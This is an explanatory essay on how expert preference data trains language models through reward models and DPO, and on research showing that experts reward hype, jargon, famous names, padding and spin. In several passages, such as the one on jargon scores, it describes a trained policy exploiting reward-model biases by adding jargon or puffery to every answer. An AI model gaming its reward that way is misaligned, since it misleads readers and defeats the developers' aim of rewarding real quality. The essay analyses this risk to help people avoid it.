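# Training AI on expert feedback when the experts' field rewards inflated writing

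## How expert feedback trains a model, and what counts as puffery

Expert feedback is any judgement by a specialist that developers use to train or grade an AI model. Examples are a lawyer's choice of the better of two draft contracts, and a referee's old review of a conference paper that ends up in a training set. The developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, buy such judgements on a large scale. *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports that the recruiting company Mercor places tens of thousands of professionals in part-time contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Recruiters have advertised $400 an hour for attorneys, according to *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (PYMNTS, 2026).

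In some fields, experts have learned to favour writing with famous names, needless jargon and claims that go beyond the evidence. A model trained on their judgements can learn to write this way while also learning from their expertise. Puffery here means any feature of a text that raises its standing with readers without adding evidence, argument or clarity.

Developers need experts most where a computer cannot check the answer. Şahinuç, Dutta and Gurevych (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Scientific Writing Evaluation*, note that automatic checks work well for mathematics and code, but that nothing comparable exists for many other tasks, including those that depend on writing quality. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, say that even labelling good and bad prose takes expertise. They collected 4,729 judgements, most of them by experts, about which of two passages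 was better written. Most of the leading language models of early 2025 that they tested predicted these judgements barely better than chance. Their own best model, trained on about a thousand expert-edited passages, got 74% right.

### From a judgement to a behaviour

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the method, divides the standard recipe into three steps. Developers first train a language model to answer requests rather than only continue a text. They then collect human preferences and use them to train a second model, the reward model, which assigns a text a single numerical score. Finally, they adjust the first model, called the policy, so that its answers score well.

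The training data consists of preference pairs, each made up of two answers to the same request and a label recording which one a judge preferred. Lambert points out that the preferred answer need not be correct, only better than the other, and that a model can still learn from pairs in which both answers are wrong. Labels are relative for style too, so if both answers are inflated, a model can't learn from that pair that the judge would have preferred a plain answer.

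To get from pairs to scores, most reward models rely on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B is the logistic function of the difference in their scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = score of A − score of B

Suppose a reward model gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.4. The difference is 0.8, e^(−0.8) is about 0.45, and 1/(1 + 0.45) is about 0.69, so the model predicts that a judge would pick A 69% of the time. The prediction depends only on the difference, so scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would also give 69%, and two equal scores always give 50%.

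For each pair, training then penalizes the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the answer the expert chose. If the expert chose A, the penalty is −ln 0.69, or 0.37, and a small correction slightly widens the gap between the scores. If the expert chose B, the penalty is −ln 0.31, or 1.17, and a correction about twice as strong raises B's score and lowers A's. Over many thousands of pairs, the scores drift towards values that reproduce how often experts chose one sort of answer over another, without taking into account why they chose it.

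From here on the reward model stands in for the judges. The policy writes several answers to a request, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes the higher-scoring answers more likely next time. Since the score is only an estimate of what people want, developers also subtract a penalty for straying too far from the model they started with, as *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) sets out in its overview of the method. The policy therefore maximises, roughly,

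average score − β × distance from the starting model

with β a number that the developer picks. The penalty restrains the hunt for high scores in general. It does not single out puffery or any other fault.

Some developers skip the reward model and use direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that trains the policy on the preference pairs themselves. This simplifies training, but the labels are the same, so the policy still learns whatever preferences the experts expressed in them.

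### The forms expert feedback takes

Feedback is usually a comparison between two answers, A and B. Lambert describes scales of five or eight steps that run from a strong preference for A to a strong preference for B, although developers commonly reduce the response to A or B before training. Experts can also rate each answer separately, say from 1 to 5, and a developer can make a preference pair from any two answers to the same request with different ratings.

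Edits give more detailed feedback than preferences. Two answers written independently may differ in a dozen ways, and a preference alone doesn't show which differences mattered. Chakrabarty and colleagues used 1,282 AI-written passages that professional writers had edited, and treated each edited version as preferred to its draft. The faults such writers find in AI prose include clichés, purple prose and unnecessary exposition, so at least some experts remove puffery when they edit.

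A rubric is a list of criteria for judging the answer to a request, often with weights. An AI judge (a language model that grades texts) checks each answer against the list, and the result becomes the reward. Lambert reprints a rubric for a request to suggest museum exhibits, which mixes hard rules such as "exactly five distinct artifacts" with looser principles such as avoiding irrelevant detail. Experts contribute by writing or correcting the criteria. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), language models drafted the rubrics, and the drafts matched human preferences more accurately when the models had a reference answer to work from. In *ClinAlign* (2026), rubrics that doctors had edited trained better models than the unedited versions did.

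Models can also learn from community feedback, the signals that a field produces in its ordinary work. *ReviewGuard* (2026) trained a model to imitate the reviews and ratings of 16,861 papers on OpenReview, a website that hosts conference reviews. *ReviewRL* (Zeng, Tian and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to review a paper and predict its rating, with part of the reward based on how close the prediction came to the average human rating. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) used citations, treating the more cited of two papers as the preferred one.

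All these forms of feedback end up as scores or preferences, and the training algorithm treats them much the same way, but people gave them for different purposes. A lawyer on contract knows she is teaching a model, while a conference reviewer in 2019 was deciding whether to accept a paper, and nobody had asked him to separate the quality of the work from the impression it made.

### Telling puffery from technical writing

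Take an invented study of weekly quizzes in schools. A plain report of it might run:

> We gave 240 pupils in six schools a ten-minute quiz every week for a term. On the final exam they scored 4 points higher, out of 100, than 240 similar pupils who took no quizzes. We did not test whether the gain lasted.

An inflated version:

> Building on the seminal programme of a Nobel laureate's laboratory, our team at a world-leading university presents a groundbreaking paradigm of high-frequency formative retrieval assessment. In a robust multi-site cohort (six schools, 240 learners per arm), ten-minute weekly assessment instances delivered over one academic term produced a transformative 4-point enhancement, on a 100-point scale, in summative attainment relative to a matched non-assessed comparator group, with profound implications for education worldwide. The longitudinal durability of this enhancement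 constitutes a rich avenue for future inquiry.

The inflated version is nearly twice as long and reports the same experiment. It uses "assessment instances" to mean quizzes, and "transformative" is too strong a word for a gain of 4 points out of 100. Nobody checked whether the gain lasted, but the inflated version presents this gap as a "rich avenue", which a hurried reader could take for a strength. The laureate and the world-leading university are status cues, meaning signs of rank rather than of content. They may be some evidence of how careful the team was, but they add no information about what it found.

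The word "matched" is harder to dismiss, because in research design it usually means that the researchers paired pupils on measured traits such as earlier grades. If they did, "matched" tells a trained reader more than "similar" does, at no extra length, and the plain version should use it. If they didn't, the word is puffery and also a false claim. Whether a word is a technical term or jargon therefore depends on whether a plainer phrase would lose meaning or take up more room, which a list of words can't show. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025), a study of how style influences reward models, similarly treats jargon as specialised vocabulary where the answer doesn't need it. In its example, a sentence saying that exercise helps people keep a healthy blood pressure becomes one about "hemodynamic homeostasis".

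Citations need the same care. A reference to the trial behind a recommended dose supports the recommendation, and without it the reader has only the author's word. The reference to the laureate's programme supports nothing in the paragraph, since every finding would stand without it. Claims of novelty can also be proper. A reader can check the claim that "no earlier trial followed quizzed pupils for more than a term", but not the claim that a study is "groundbreaking", and a field has good reason to reward the first if it's true.

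A passage can be hard to read without being puffery. A proof with nine cases is hard to follow even in the plainest prose. If an editor can make a passage easy to read without losing anything, the wording was the problem. But if the easier version drops a condition or blurs a distinction, at least part of the difficulty comes from the subject.

Applying these tests often takes an expert. An outsider can't tell whether "matched" is accurate or whether a simpler proof has skipped a case, so replacing the experts with lay readers would lose some of the knowledge that made the feedback valuable. But the people best placed to spot a field's puffery also learned to write in that field, and perhaps to admire its style.

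### Why more experts do not cure a shared bias

An individual expert may be tired, dislike the method or misread a table. The resulting errors point in different directions, so they largely cancel when a developer averages feedback from enough experts, but averaging doesn't remove a taste that the whole panel shares.

Suppose the plain report of the quiz study deserves half a point more than the inflated one on a ten-point scale, but everyone trained in the field gives inflated prose a bonus of one point. Experts will then rate the inflated version half a point higher on average. Suppose also that each expert's estimate of the gap has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2 points. A single expert then prefers the inflated version about 60% of the time, the average of four experts favours it 69% of the time, and the average of a hundred favours it more than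 99% of the time. Adding experts therefore makes the panel more likely to choose the wrong version. Without the shared bonus, the same hundred experts would have picked the plain version just as reliably.

As a rule of thumb, Lambert describes human data as "high-noise and low-bias", whereas labels from AI judges are consistent but can share the same bias. That seems a reasonable starting point for general chat, with judges from many backgrounds. It's less safe for a profession whose members had the same training and learned to write for the same reviewers. Lambert also warns that biases in preference data pass easily into the final model, and that some reflect human habits that nobody thinks to mention in the instructions to judges. Averaging several people's scores doesn't remove a bias they all share. Zeng and colleagues, for example, use a reward that treats the mean of several reviewers'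 scores as the "ground truth" for each paper. If those reviewers all add half a point for an impressive manner, a model earns the most on that part of the reward by adding half a point too.

The Bradley-Terry formula offers no protection, because it assumes that each answer has an underlying strength that judges report with noise. Any consistent preference among the judges is counted as part of that strength. A developer who looks at the labels will see that experts tend to choose answers full of technical vocabulary, but can't tell why, because two explanations can produce exactly the same data. Those answers may have been better, since people who know a subject tend to use its terms, or the terms themselves may have impressed the experts.

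Bharadwaj and colleagues found this ambiguity in a sample of 2,500 answer pairs from a widely used training set for reward models. When only one answer in a pair contained jargon, human judges had chosen it 54.4% of the time. But when the researchers had people compare answers rewritten to differ mainly in jargon, the link between jargon and preference was weaker. The researchers suggest that jargon in ordinary data appears alongside other features that nobody has controlled for. The people comparing the rewritten answers were online workers rather than members of a profession, so the result is little evidence of how much lawyers or economists like jargon. It does show that judges can choose answers with a feature more often for reasons other than liking that feature.

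The preference for jargon looks modest, but it can still matter. By the formula, a 54.4% preference corresponds to a score gap of about 0.18, far less than the 0.8 between answers A and B. But a human judge meets jargon only where a writer happened to use it, while a policy can add it to every answer and gain the 0.18 each time, without whatever knowledge used to come with the vocabulary. Reward models can also exaggerate the preference they find in their data. To find out which explanation holds in a given field, a developer needs information that the labels don't contain, such as experts' verdicts on two texts that differ only in jargon, or the experts' own account of what they meant to reward.

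## Why expert communities reward inflated writing, and whether experts approve of it

Promotional language has spread in biomedical research within the span of one career. In *Trends in the Use of Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts*, Millar, Batalo and Budgell (2022) searched 901,717 abstracts of projects supported between 1985 and 2020 by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research in the United States. They selected adjectives whose frequency had changed between the first and last years, and two of them, a linguist and a biomedical researcher, read the candidates in context. They considered a use promotional if a writer could delete the word or replace it with a neutral one without losing information, and they counted a word as hype if more than 30% of its uses were promotional.

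Of the 139 adjectives that met this test, 130 became more common and 9 became less common. Together, the 139 gained about 7,000 uses per million words, or nearly three more per abstract of average length. The share of abstracts containing at least one rose from 72% in 1985 to 97% in 2020. Adjectives as a whole did not become more common, so the promotional ones displaced others. "Novel" increased the most and appeared in 36% of abstracts by 2020. "Important" became less common while "critical" became more common. This fits what linguists call semantic bleaching, in which people overuse a strong word until it means little more than the weaker one it replaced.

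Some of this language may be accurate, since a dataset that a biologist calls "massive" today would have been massive in 1985. Millar and colleagues had no rejected applications to compare, so their counts don't show whether hype helps to win a grant. Other researchers have tested that more directly. Scientists also seem to use more of this language in their papers. In *Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts of Publications* (2023), Millar's team searched 2.4 million abstracts of papers from NIH-funded research and found that 133 of the 139 adjectives had become more common there too.

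### What writers gain

Competition for money probably explains part of the rise. NIH reviewers score applications on criteria that include "significance" and "innovation", and applicants may feel they have to echo the terms. The agency's own funding announcements use the same vocabulary. In *Trends in the Use of Promotional Language (Hype)* (2022), Millar and colleagues studied 16,495 of them and found all but one of the 139 adjectives, whose combined frequency rose by 41% between 1992 and 2020. One 2020 announcement quoted in the study asked applicants how they would keep up their "creative, groundbreaking, paradigm-shifting, or transformative research", which would be hard to answer with a proposal for careful, incremental work. For 55 of the adjectives, use in announcements and use in applications followed similar trends, but this is weak evidence of cause, because any two series that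 rise for thirty years will correlate.

Competition explains boasting better than it explains obscurity, since a reviewer with a stack of applications has no obvious reason to want ones that are harder to read. Sociologists have looked instead at what readers infer about a writer from the style. Pierre Bourdieu, in the essays collected in English as *Language and Symbolic Power*, compared speech to goods on a market. A way of speaking that takes years of schooling to acquire is scarce, and listeners grant those who have it more authority than the content alone would give them. Bourdieu called this advantage a profit of distinction.

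Michael Billig, himself a social scientist, argues in *Learn to Write Badly* (2013) that academics in the social sciences pile up abstract nouns where a sentence about people doing things would be more exact, and that students learn these nouns as part of joining a school of thought. A sociologist who writes about "the marketisation of care", for instance, doesn't have to state who began charging whom. Billig puts much of the blame on the pressure on academics to publish constantly and promote their own approach. Stanislav Andreski had made a harsher criticism in 1971. Oxenham and Sutton (2015), in *Words and sorcery*, recall his complaint about an "abundance of pompous bluff and paucity of new ideas", with jargon used to hide the lack of ideas.

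Judges' criteria are more mixed than these accounts suggest. For *How Professors Think* (2009), the sociologist Michèle Lamont interviewed academics who had served on twelve funding panels in the social sciences and humanities. They valued clarity, originality and significance, but they also admired less definable qualities, such as elegance and signs of intelligence, which Lamont connects partly to a person's upbringing and education. A panel can therefore sincerely want clear proposals and still reward applicants for sounding like the kind of scholar it admires.

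Citations can serve a similar purpose. In *Referencing as Persuasion* (1977), the sociologist Nigel Gilbert argued that scientists cite to persuade. An author borrows some authority by citing papers that the intended readers already regard as important and correct. The choice of papers also shows which camp the author belongs to. Such citations aren't worthless, since a paper has usually done something to earn its standing.

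Economists would call much of this behaviour signalling. A signal is informative only if it takes more effort from people who lack the quality it is meant to show. Suppose any author would work up to ten extra hours to get a paper into a journal, and writing in the field's idiom takes an expert two extra hours and an outsider fifteen. Only experts will use the idiom, so reviewers who favour it will tend to pick experts. If outsiders learn to do it in three hours, everyone will use the idiom and it will no longer distinguish experts from outsiders, though reviewers may go on rewarding it out of habit. A language model can produce the idiom in almost no time.

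Jargon seems to be an unreliable sign of status. *Compensatory Conspicuous Communication* compared the titles of 64,000 dissertations and found more jargon in those from lower-status universities. In experiments, people assigned to a low-status position also used more jargon, because they thought more about how the audience would judge them and less about being clear. The jargon may not help them. According to the study's lead author, other research by the team found that people are more likely to dismiss the same words as jargon when a low-status person uses them.

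In *The Guru Effect*, Sperber tries to explain why readers so often think a passage is profound when they have failed to understand it. People ordinarily assume that a speaker has something to say that is worth the effort of understanding. If they trust an author with a reputation and still can't find the meaning, they may conclude that it is too deep for them rather than that it isn't there. An unknown student who wrote the same passage would seem confused. The effect can then grow, because each admirer takes the others' admiration as further evidence, and few have any reason to announce that they found nothing after putting in so much work. Sperber calls the result a runaway process of overappreciation.

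### Experiments with professors and students

Two well-known sets of experiments tested whether difficult prose impresses readers, and their results conflict. In *Unintelligible Management Research and Academic Prestige*, Armstrong (1980) began by asking 20 academics to rate the prestige of ten management journals. He compared their ratings with a readability score based on word and sentence length. The harder journals had more prestige, with a correlation of 0.67. That figure is uncertain because it comes from only ten journals, and after correcting for the small sample, Armstrong estimated that readability explained 13% of the variation in prestige. The list also ranged from *Administrative Science Quarterly*, a research journal, to *Supervisory Management*, a magazine for supervisors, and professors would presumably rank the research journal higher regardless of its prose.

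In a more informative experiment, Armstrong rewrote the concluding sections of four published papers in easier language, cutting unnecessary words, replacing difficult ones and splitting long sentences. He also wrote a harder version for two of the papers. He then asked 32 management professors, most of whom had refereed for journals, to rate the competence of the research from 1 to 7. Each professor received one version of each passage, without the names of authors or journals.

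| Passage | Easier version | Original | Harder version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 3.7 | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 3.6 | none |
| 4 | 2.9 | 4.6 | none |

The professors ranked the easier version last every time. Armstrong called this modest support for the idea that academics gain prestige by being unintelligible, but the harder versions did not beat the originals. In a later comment, *Readability and Prestige in Scientific Journals*, Armstrong (1989) proposed that prose has to be difficult enough to look like research, but that extra difficulty beyond that point brings no further benefit. The easy versions were far easier than even the most readable journals, so the professors may have marked them down for not looking like journal articles. Armstrong also did the rewriting himself and reported no independent check that it had preserved the content. He cut adverbs, and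 if one of them was "probably", the cut changed a claim and gave the professors a reason to prefer the original.

For *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity* (2005), Oppenheimer surveyed 110 Stanford undergraduates, and 86.4% admitted to having used complicated language to make an essay sound more valid or intelligent. He then ran experiments, also on Stanford undergraduates, to test whether this works. In the first, 71 students read an excerpt from an application essay for graduate study in English and decided whether to admit the applicant. Some read the original. Others read a version in which Oppenheimer had replaced every noun, verb and adjective, or every third one, with its longest synonym in a word processor's thesaurus. On a scale from −7 (a confident rejection) to 7 (a confident acceptance), the originals averaged 0.67, the partly inflated essays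 −0.17 and the fully inflated ones −2.1.

Words taken from a thesaurus are often wrong for the context, so Oppenheimer tried other methods. He gave 39 students one of two published translations of the same paragraph by Descartes. Those who read the simpler translation rated the author as more intelligent, both when they knew the author was Descartes (6.5 against 5.6 out of 7) and when they did not (4.7 against 4.0). Knowing the author raised ratings more than the simpler translation did, but it didn't make the difficult translation more impressive than the simple one, which the guru effect might lead one to expect. In another experiment, he replaced the long words in a sociology dissertation abstract with shorter ones, and students' ratings of the author rose from 4.26 to 4.80.

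These differences are all in the same direction, but the statistical evidence is weaker than it looks. Oppenheimer reports that the effect of complexity in the admissions essays was significant at the 0.05 level, but the test statistic he gives corresponds to a p-value of about 0.09. The case depends more on the agreement between experiments than on any one of them.

Professors may reward difficult writing while lay readers do not, which would reconcile Armstrong's findings with Oppenheimer's, but neither man gave the same texts to both groups. Oppenheimer raised this possibility himself. Experts find their own jargon easier to read than outsiders do, and they might take its absence as a sign that the writer isn't one of them. Armstrong cites an experiment in which MBA students, who were partway into the profession, also rated harder passages as more competent. The two men's studies differed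 in many other ways, however. Armstrong asked about the quality of research and made passages unusually simple, whereas Oppenheimer mostly asked about the author's intelligence and, in his first experiment, made the prose unusually bloated. The original did best in both that experiment and Armstrong's, so readers may partly be favoring whatever is normal in the genre.

Jargon also influences lay readers. In *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, Cruz and Lombrozo ran nine experiments with 6,698 participants. Some of the explanations were circular, such as one that said crushed candy sparks because crushing candy can produce visible light. Adding jargon such as "charged leptons" made the circular explanations more satisfying. Adding jargon to complete explanations didn't make them more satisfying, and replacing their plain wording with jargon made them less so.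 Participants seemed to assume that the technical terms filled the gap in the reasoning, and invented terms had the same effect. Asking participants to write their own explanation reduced the effect.

Oppenheimer's readers could judge an essay or an argument for themselves, so long words only got in their way. People who can't follow the substance, or who notice that something is missing, have more reason to judge by the vocabulary. An expert should therefore be hard to fool within a speciality and easier to fool just outside it. How much jargon sways a panel would then depend on how well the judges know the subject of each text, as well as on their profession. This is a guess from studies of laypeople, and Armstrong's experiment seems to count against it, because the professors were rating work in their own field.

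### The case for difficult prose

Some academics defend difficult writing on principle. In 1998 the journal *Philosophy and Literature* gave first prize in its Bad Writing Contest to a sentence by the philosopher Judith Butler. Butler replied in the *New York Times* the next year that common sense sometimes protects an unjust arrangement by making it look natural. For example, many white Americans once thought it common sense that they could own slaves. Butler argued that someone who wants to question such assumptions may not be able to do so in the language normally used to express them. *Just Being Difficult?*, a 2003 essay collection edited by Jonathan Culler and Kevin Lamb, contains further defences.

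The argument that some ideas need unfamiliar language is stronger than its critics usually allow, and it also applies outside literary theory. In ordinary English, two distant events either happen at the same time or they don't. Under Einstein's theory of relativity, observers in relative motion can disagree about this and all be right. An editor who changed "simultaneous in this frame of reference" to "at the same time" would make the sentence easier to read but restore the assumption the physicist was rejecting. The phrase "sexual harassment" is another example. Before activists at Cornell University introduced it in 1975, a woman describing what her boss was doing had to make do with words like "flirting", which made it sound harmless.

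But in both cases, a writer can explain the new term in a paragraph of plain English and then use it freely. The argument justifies a new word where the familiar one would beg the question. It is a much weaker defense of long sentences or unexplained terms. A defender could answer that some ideas take longer to learn, and that readers who insist on understanding everything at once will accept only what they already believe. Martha Nussbaum took the other side in a 1999 *New Republic* essay, arguing that Butler's obscurity bullies readers into supposing that something significant must be going on, which Sperber calls the guru effect.

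Which side is right about a passage depends on whether a plainer version would lose part of the meaning.

### Whether lawyers like legalese

Law is a good place to find out whether experts approve of their profession's style, since lawyers write some of the hardest prose there is and have heard complaints about it for decades. Eric Martínez, Frank Mollica and Edward Gibson studied the question in *Even Lawyers Do Not Like Legalese*, published in 2023. As MIT recounts, they began with five possible reasons why lawyers write as they do:

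- Lawyers know the style so well that they don't realise how hard it is for others, which psychologists call the curse of knowledge.
- They copy old contracts and edit them.
- They want to sound like lawyers to their colleagues.
- They want to protect their business, because clients who can't read a contract have to pay someone who can.
- Legal content is too complicated to express more simply.

In the first experiment, more than 100 lawyers read contract extracts in legalese and in plainer English, then answered questions about them. According to Big Think, there were twelve pairs of extracts. The plainer versions mostly avoided centre-embedding, the practice of interrupting a sentence with a long definition. Lawyers recalled about 45% of what they read in legalese and more than 50% of the plain versions. In an earlier study, laypeople had recalled about 38% of the legalese and between 45%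 and 50% of the plain versions, so lawyers reading legalese did roughly as well as laypeople reading plain English. The researchers took the lawyers' better recall of the plain versions as evidence against the curse of knowledge, reasoning that lawyers too familiar with legalese to notice its difficulty should have found both versions equally easy.

In the second experiment, a different group of more than 100 lawyers rated the contracts. They thought the plain contracts were better overall and just as enforceable. They were also more willing to sign them, expected clients to agree to them more readily, and said they would be more likely to hire whoever wrote them. The researchers concluded that copying was the only one of the explanations that fit. Lawyers reuse contracts that have held up before, perhaps adding a clause in the middle of a sentence each time a client needs a new restriction.

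Ken Adams, who wrote a style manual for contracts, objects in *Lawyer Attitudes to Contracts Legalese*, on his site Adams Drafting, that the legalese in the study was a caricature. One extract used "scienter", "inter se" and "hereinbefore". Adams searched the contracts that companies had filed with the US securities regulator over 60 days and found these expressions in 13, 21 and 201 of them, whereas more than 9,000 used "hereunder". He thought the supposedly simple version was ordinary legalese. If he's right, the lawyers preferred their profession's normal style to an exaggerated one, which is much less surprising. But Adams judged from the one pair that the article printed, so the others may have been more typical.

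Adams also points out that the extracts left out phrases such as "indemnify and hold harmless", which lawyers would insist on keeping because many of them believe the exact words have legal effects. The researchers could hardly have included these phrases, since the two versions would then arguably have differed in meaning, but the omission limits the finding to wording that lawyers regard as dispensable. Adams thinks it was pointless to ask about enforceability. He argues that two texts with the same meaning are equally enforceable, and he compares the question to asking whether the earth is flat. This seems too harsh, because a lawyer who wrongly thought the plain version was riskier would have a strong motive to keep using the old one, and it's useful to know that these lawyers, on the whole, did not think so.

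His last complaint is that the study reports what lawyers prefer as a group, when in his experience they vary a great deal, and he has met plenty of staunch traditionalists. This matters for expert feedback because a developer who hires six lawyers might get mostly traditionalists or mostly reformers, and would train a different model in each case.

The researchers soon had reason to doubt the copying explanation. In *Even laypeople use legalese*, Martínez, Mollica and Gibson (2024) asked 286 people to write legal texts. Those asked to write official laws used more convoluted sentences than those asked to write unofficial texts about equally complicated matters. Whether people edited an existing document or started from scratch made no detectable difference. Under what the researchers call the magic spell hypothesis, strange phrasing marks a text as having the authority to change the world,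 much as an incantation is supposed to. Copying may still matter in practice, since laypeople drafting laws in an experiment differ from lawyers reusing a client's old contract. But the participants inflated their prose because they thought a law ought to sound that way, even though they had no legal colleagues to impress and no fees to protect.

The two studies show a difference between what people write and what they prefer to read. A model trained to imitate existing contracts would learn legalese, while one trained on the 2023 ratings would learn to avoid at least the worst of it.

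### How a disliked norm survives

Pluralistic ignorance may explain why lawyers don't write plain English even if most of them would rather read it. Social psychologists use the term for cases where most members of a group privately reject a norm but believe that most of the others accept it. In a 1993 study, Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller found that Princeton students thought the average student was more comfortable with the drinking on campus than they were themselves. The average student can't be more comfortable than the students are on average, so many of them had to be wrong about their peers.

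The mistake persists because people can see how their colleagues write but not what they think of the style. Imagine a hundred lawyers, seventy of whom prefer plain drafts. All hundred write legalese because each expects colleagues to find anything else unprofessional. A newcomer reads their contracts and assumes they all approve of the style. She blames her own dislike of it on inexperience and writes legalese too, which gives the next newcomer one more example. Martínez told Scientific American that lawyers seldom admit to preferring plain language, which would help keep such a norm going.

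People may also enforce a norm they dislike. Robb Willer, Ko Kuwabara and Michael Macy showed this in a 2009 article on the false enforcement of unpopular norms. In one experiment, participants judged an academic text after seeing the opinions of others. Those who had gone along with the group under social pressure then publicly criticised the one person who had not. The researchers argue that people do this to prove their own agreement was sincere. A referee who asks for more theory and a more scholarly tone could be doing the same. In *Why Academic Journals are Unreadable*, Remus (1980) described referees as a crucial part of the problem. Armstrong heard of an author who rewrote a paper for clarity and had it rejected by a journal, which then accepted her first draft.

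For expert writing, though, pluralistic ignorance remains a hypothesis. To confirm it, researchers would have to compare what experts prefer with what they think their colleagues prefer. The lawyers in the 2023 study gave their own view and guessed at their clients', not their colleagues', so the study shows at most half of the pattern. A norm can also persist without support for other reasons. Grant applicants may know that everyone is tired of "transformative" and still use it, because whoever stops first could lose funding. Publishing a survey might end pluralistic ignorance, but it wouldn't change those applicants' incentives.

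A third possibility is that some experts sincerely believe in clarity but, without noticing, treat difficulty as a sign of competence. Before his experiments, Armstrong asked eight members of two professional societies whether clear writing helps when submitting a paper, and all eight said it does. Yet the professors who rated his passages gave the clearest ones the lowest marks, even though they had no panel of colleagues to impress. This kind of bias would be harder to avoid when collecting expert feedback. Asking for private opinions would reveal what the lawyers think of legalese, but Armstrong's professors had already given theirs in a questionnaire, and their answers were still biased.

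## Measuring how far expert judgements follow status and style

Armstrong's results suggest that what experts say they value can be a poor guide to what sways them. A more direct test is to change one feature of a text and randomly assign experts to read one version or the other. With enough experts in each group, a consistent difference between the groups' judgements can be attributed to that feature.

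### A famous name on the same paper

Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, tested the effect of status with a finance paper by two of them, Vernon Smith and Sabiou Inoua. Smith won the 2002 Nobel Memorial Prize in economics and had about 54,000 citations, while Inoua was an early-career researcher with 42. Both worked at the same institute, so differences in institutional prestige couldn't affect the comparison. A finance journal invited about 3,300 researchers to review the paper and showed each of them Smith's name, Inoua's name or no name. No draft was online, so the reviewers couldn't look up the authors.

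Smith's name also attracted reviewers. Of the researchers who replied, 38.5% agreed to review when the invitation named Smith, 30.7% when it named nobody and 28.5% when it named Inoua. Someone who agrees because of a name may be kinder from the start, so the main comparison uses only the 313 reports from reviewers whose invitation named nobody. These reviewers saw a name, if any, only on the manuscript.

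| Name on the manuscript | Reports | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision | Accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 101 | 65% | 25% | 8% | 2% |
| None | 110 | 48% | 28% | 22% | 2% |
| Smith | 102 | 23% | 19% | 38% | 21% |

The reviewers also answered questions about the content. About 20% of those who saw Inoua's name agreed that the information was new, compared with about 35% of those who saw no name and 60% of those who saw Smith's. In each group, almost the same share agreed that the data supported the conclusions.

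A laureate's record is some evidence that he took care over the parts of the work reviewers can't check. But reviewers can largely judge from the manuscript whether the data support the conclusions, and the manuscript was identical. Experience made little difference, since reviewers with many citations of their own responded to the names much as others did.

The study used only one paper and one very famous author, so the effect could be much smaller elsewhere. When the invitation named Inoua, the people who agreed to review were milder, and his disadvantage compared with anonymous review was no longer statistically significant, though Smith's advantage remained. A developer who trains a model on a journal's old reviews therefore inherits the effect of names on both who chose to review and what they wrote.

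### Padding, spin and plain English

A language model can easily write more, even though it can't win the prizes that give human authors status. In *Peer reviews of peer reviews*, Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2025) tested whether experts reward useless length. They took ten reviews of papers submitted to NeurIPS 2022, a leading machine-learning conference, and padded them from an average of 268 words to 755. The padding repeated the review's summary, copied in the paper's abstract and wrote out answers the reviewer had already given by ticking a box. Then 458 people who had reviewed or overseen other papers at the conference each rated either the original or the padded version of one review, with the paper at hand.

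On a seven-point scale, the padded reviews averaged 4.29 and the originals 3.73. Goldberg and colleagues also calculated the chance that a randomly chosen evaluator of the padded version gave a higher score than a randomly chosen evaluator of the original, counting a tie as half. If padding made no difference, the chance would be 50%. It was 64%, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 69%.

The evaluators favoured the padded reviews most on coverage, where the figure was 71%. This is perhaps understandable, since a review that contains the paper's abstract does mention more of the paper. But they also thought these reviews supported their criticisms better and showed more understanding, although the padding added no criticism or evidence. The evaluators were volunteers who knew they were in an experiment, and nothing depended on their scores. They might have read more carefully if a colleague's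 award had been at stake.

The same study suggests that experts' judgements can be biased when they have an interest in what they are judging. Authors rated reviews of their own papers, and the researchers matched 418 pairs of these reviews, one favourable and one unfavourable, that were similar in length and had received about equal ratings from other evaluators. Authors rated the favourable review 1.4 points higher on average, more than twice the effect of the padding.

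Overstated claims can also sway specialists. In *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles*, Boutron and colleagues (2014) studied spin, which they define as reporting that makes a treatment look more beneficial than the results show. They took published abstracts with spin in their conclusions, from cancer trials that had found no statistically significant effect on their main outcome, and rewrote them without the spin. Of 300 clinicians, half read an original abstract and half read a rewritten one. Those who read an original rated the treatment as more likely to benefit patients, by an average of 0.71 points on a scale from 0 to 10 (confidence interval 0.07 to 1.35).

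The clinicians rated the trials with spin lower for rigour than the others, at 4.5 against 5.1, according to The ASCO Post's *Abstract 'Spin' Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome*. They seem to have noticed that something was wrong and still come away with a better opinion of the treatment. A developer would therefore have got labels that penalised spin by asking which trial was more rigorous, but labels that rewarded it by asking about the treatment.

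However, spin can include omitting the main result or safety data as well as inflating the wording, so an abstract without spin may contain more information. The trial therefore measured how clinicians respond to misleading reporting, which includes more than inflated wording. Readers of health journalism may be more susceptible. In *three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of spin* in news stories, spin raised the same rating by 1.7 points for preclinical studies and 1.8 for early trials in patients, though the stories and treatments were different.

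Experts reward clarity as well as puffery, so a developer can't simply train a model to do the opposite of what they like. In *Writing Matters*, Feld, Lines and Ross (2023) collected 30 papers by economics PhD students in New Zealand and had two professional editors make each one easier to understand, which took about six hours per paper. Thirty economists then judged ten papers each, five original and five edited. No economist saw both versions of a paper, and only six guessed that the study was about writing.

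The economists rated the edited papers 0.4 points higher on a scale from 0 to 10, or 0.2 standard deviations. Their estimated chance of accepting a paper for a conference rose by 8.4 percentage points from a baseline of about 59%. This gain was 11 points for the worse-written half of the papers and about 6 for the better-written half, but the difference could be due to chance. The economists spent a median of four and a half minutes on each paper, so the result applies best to quick screening.

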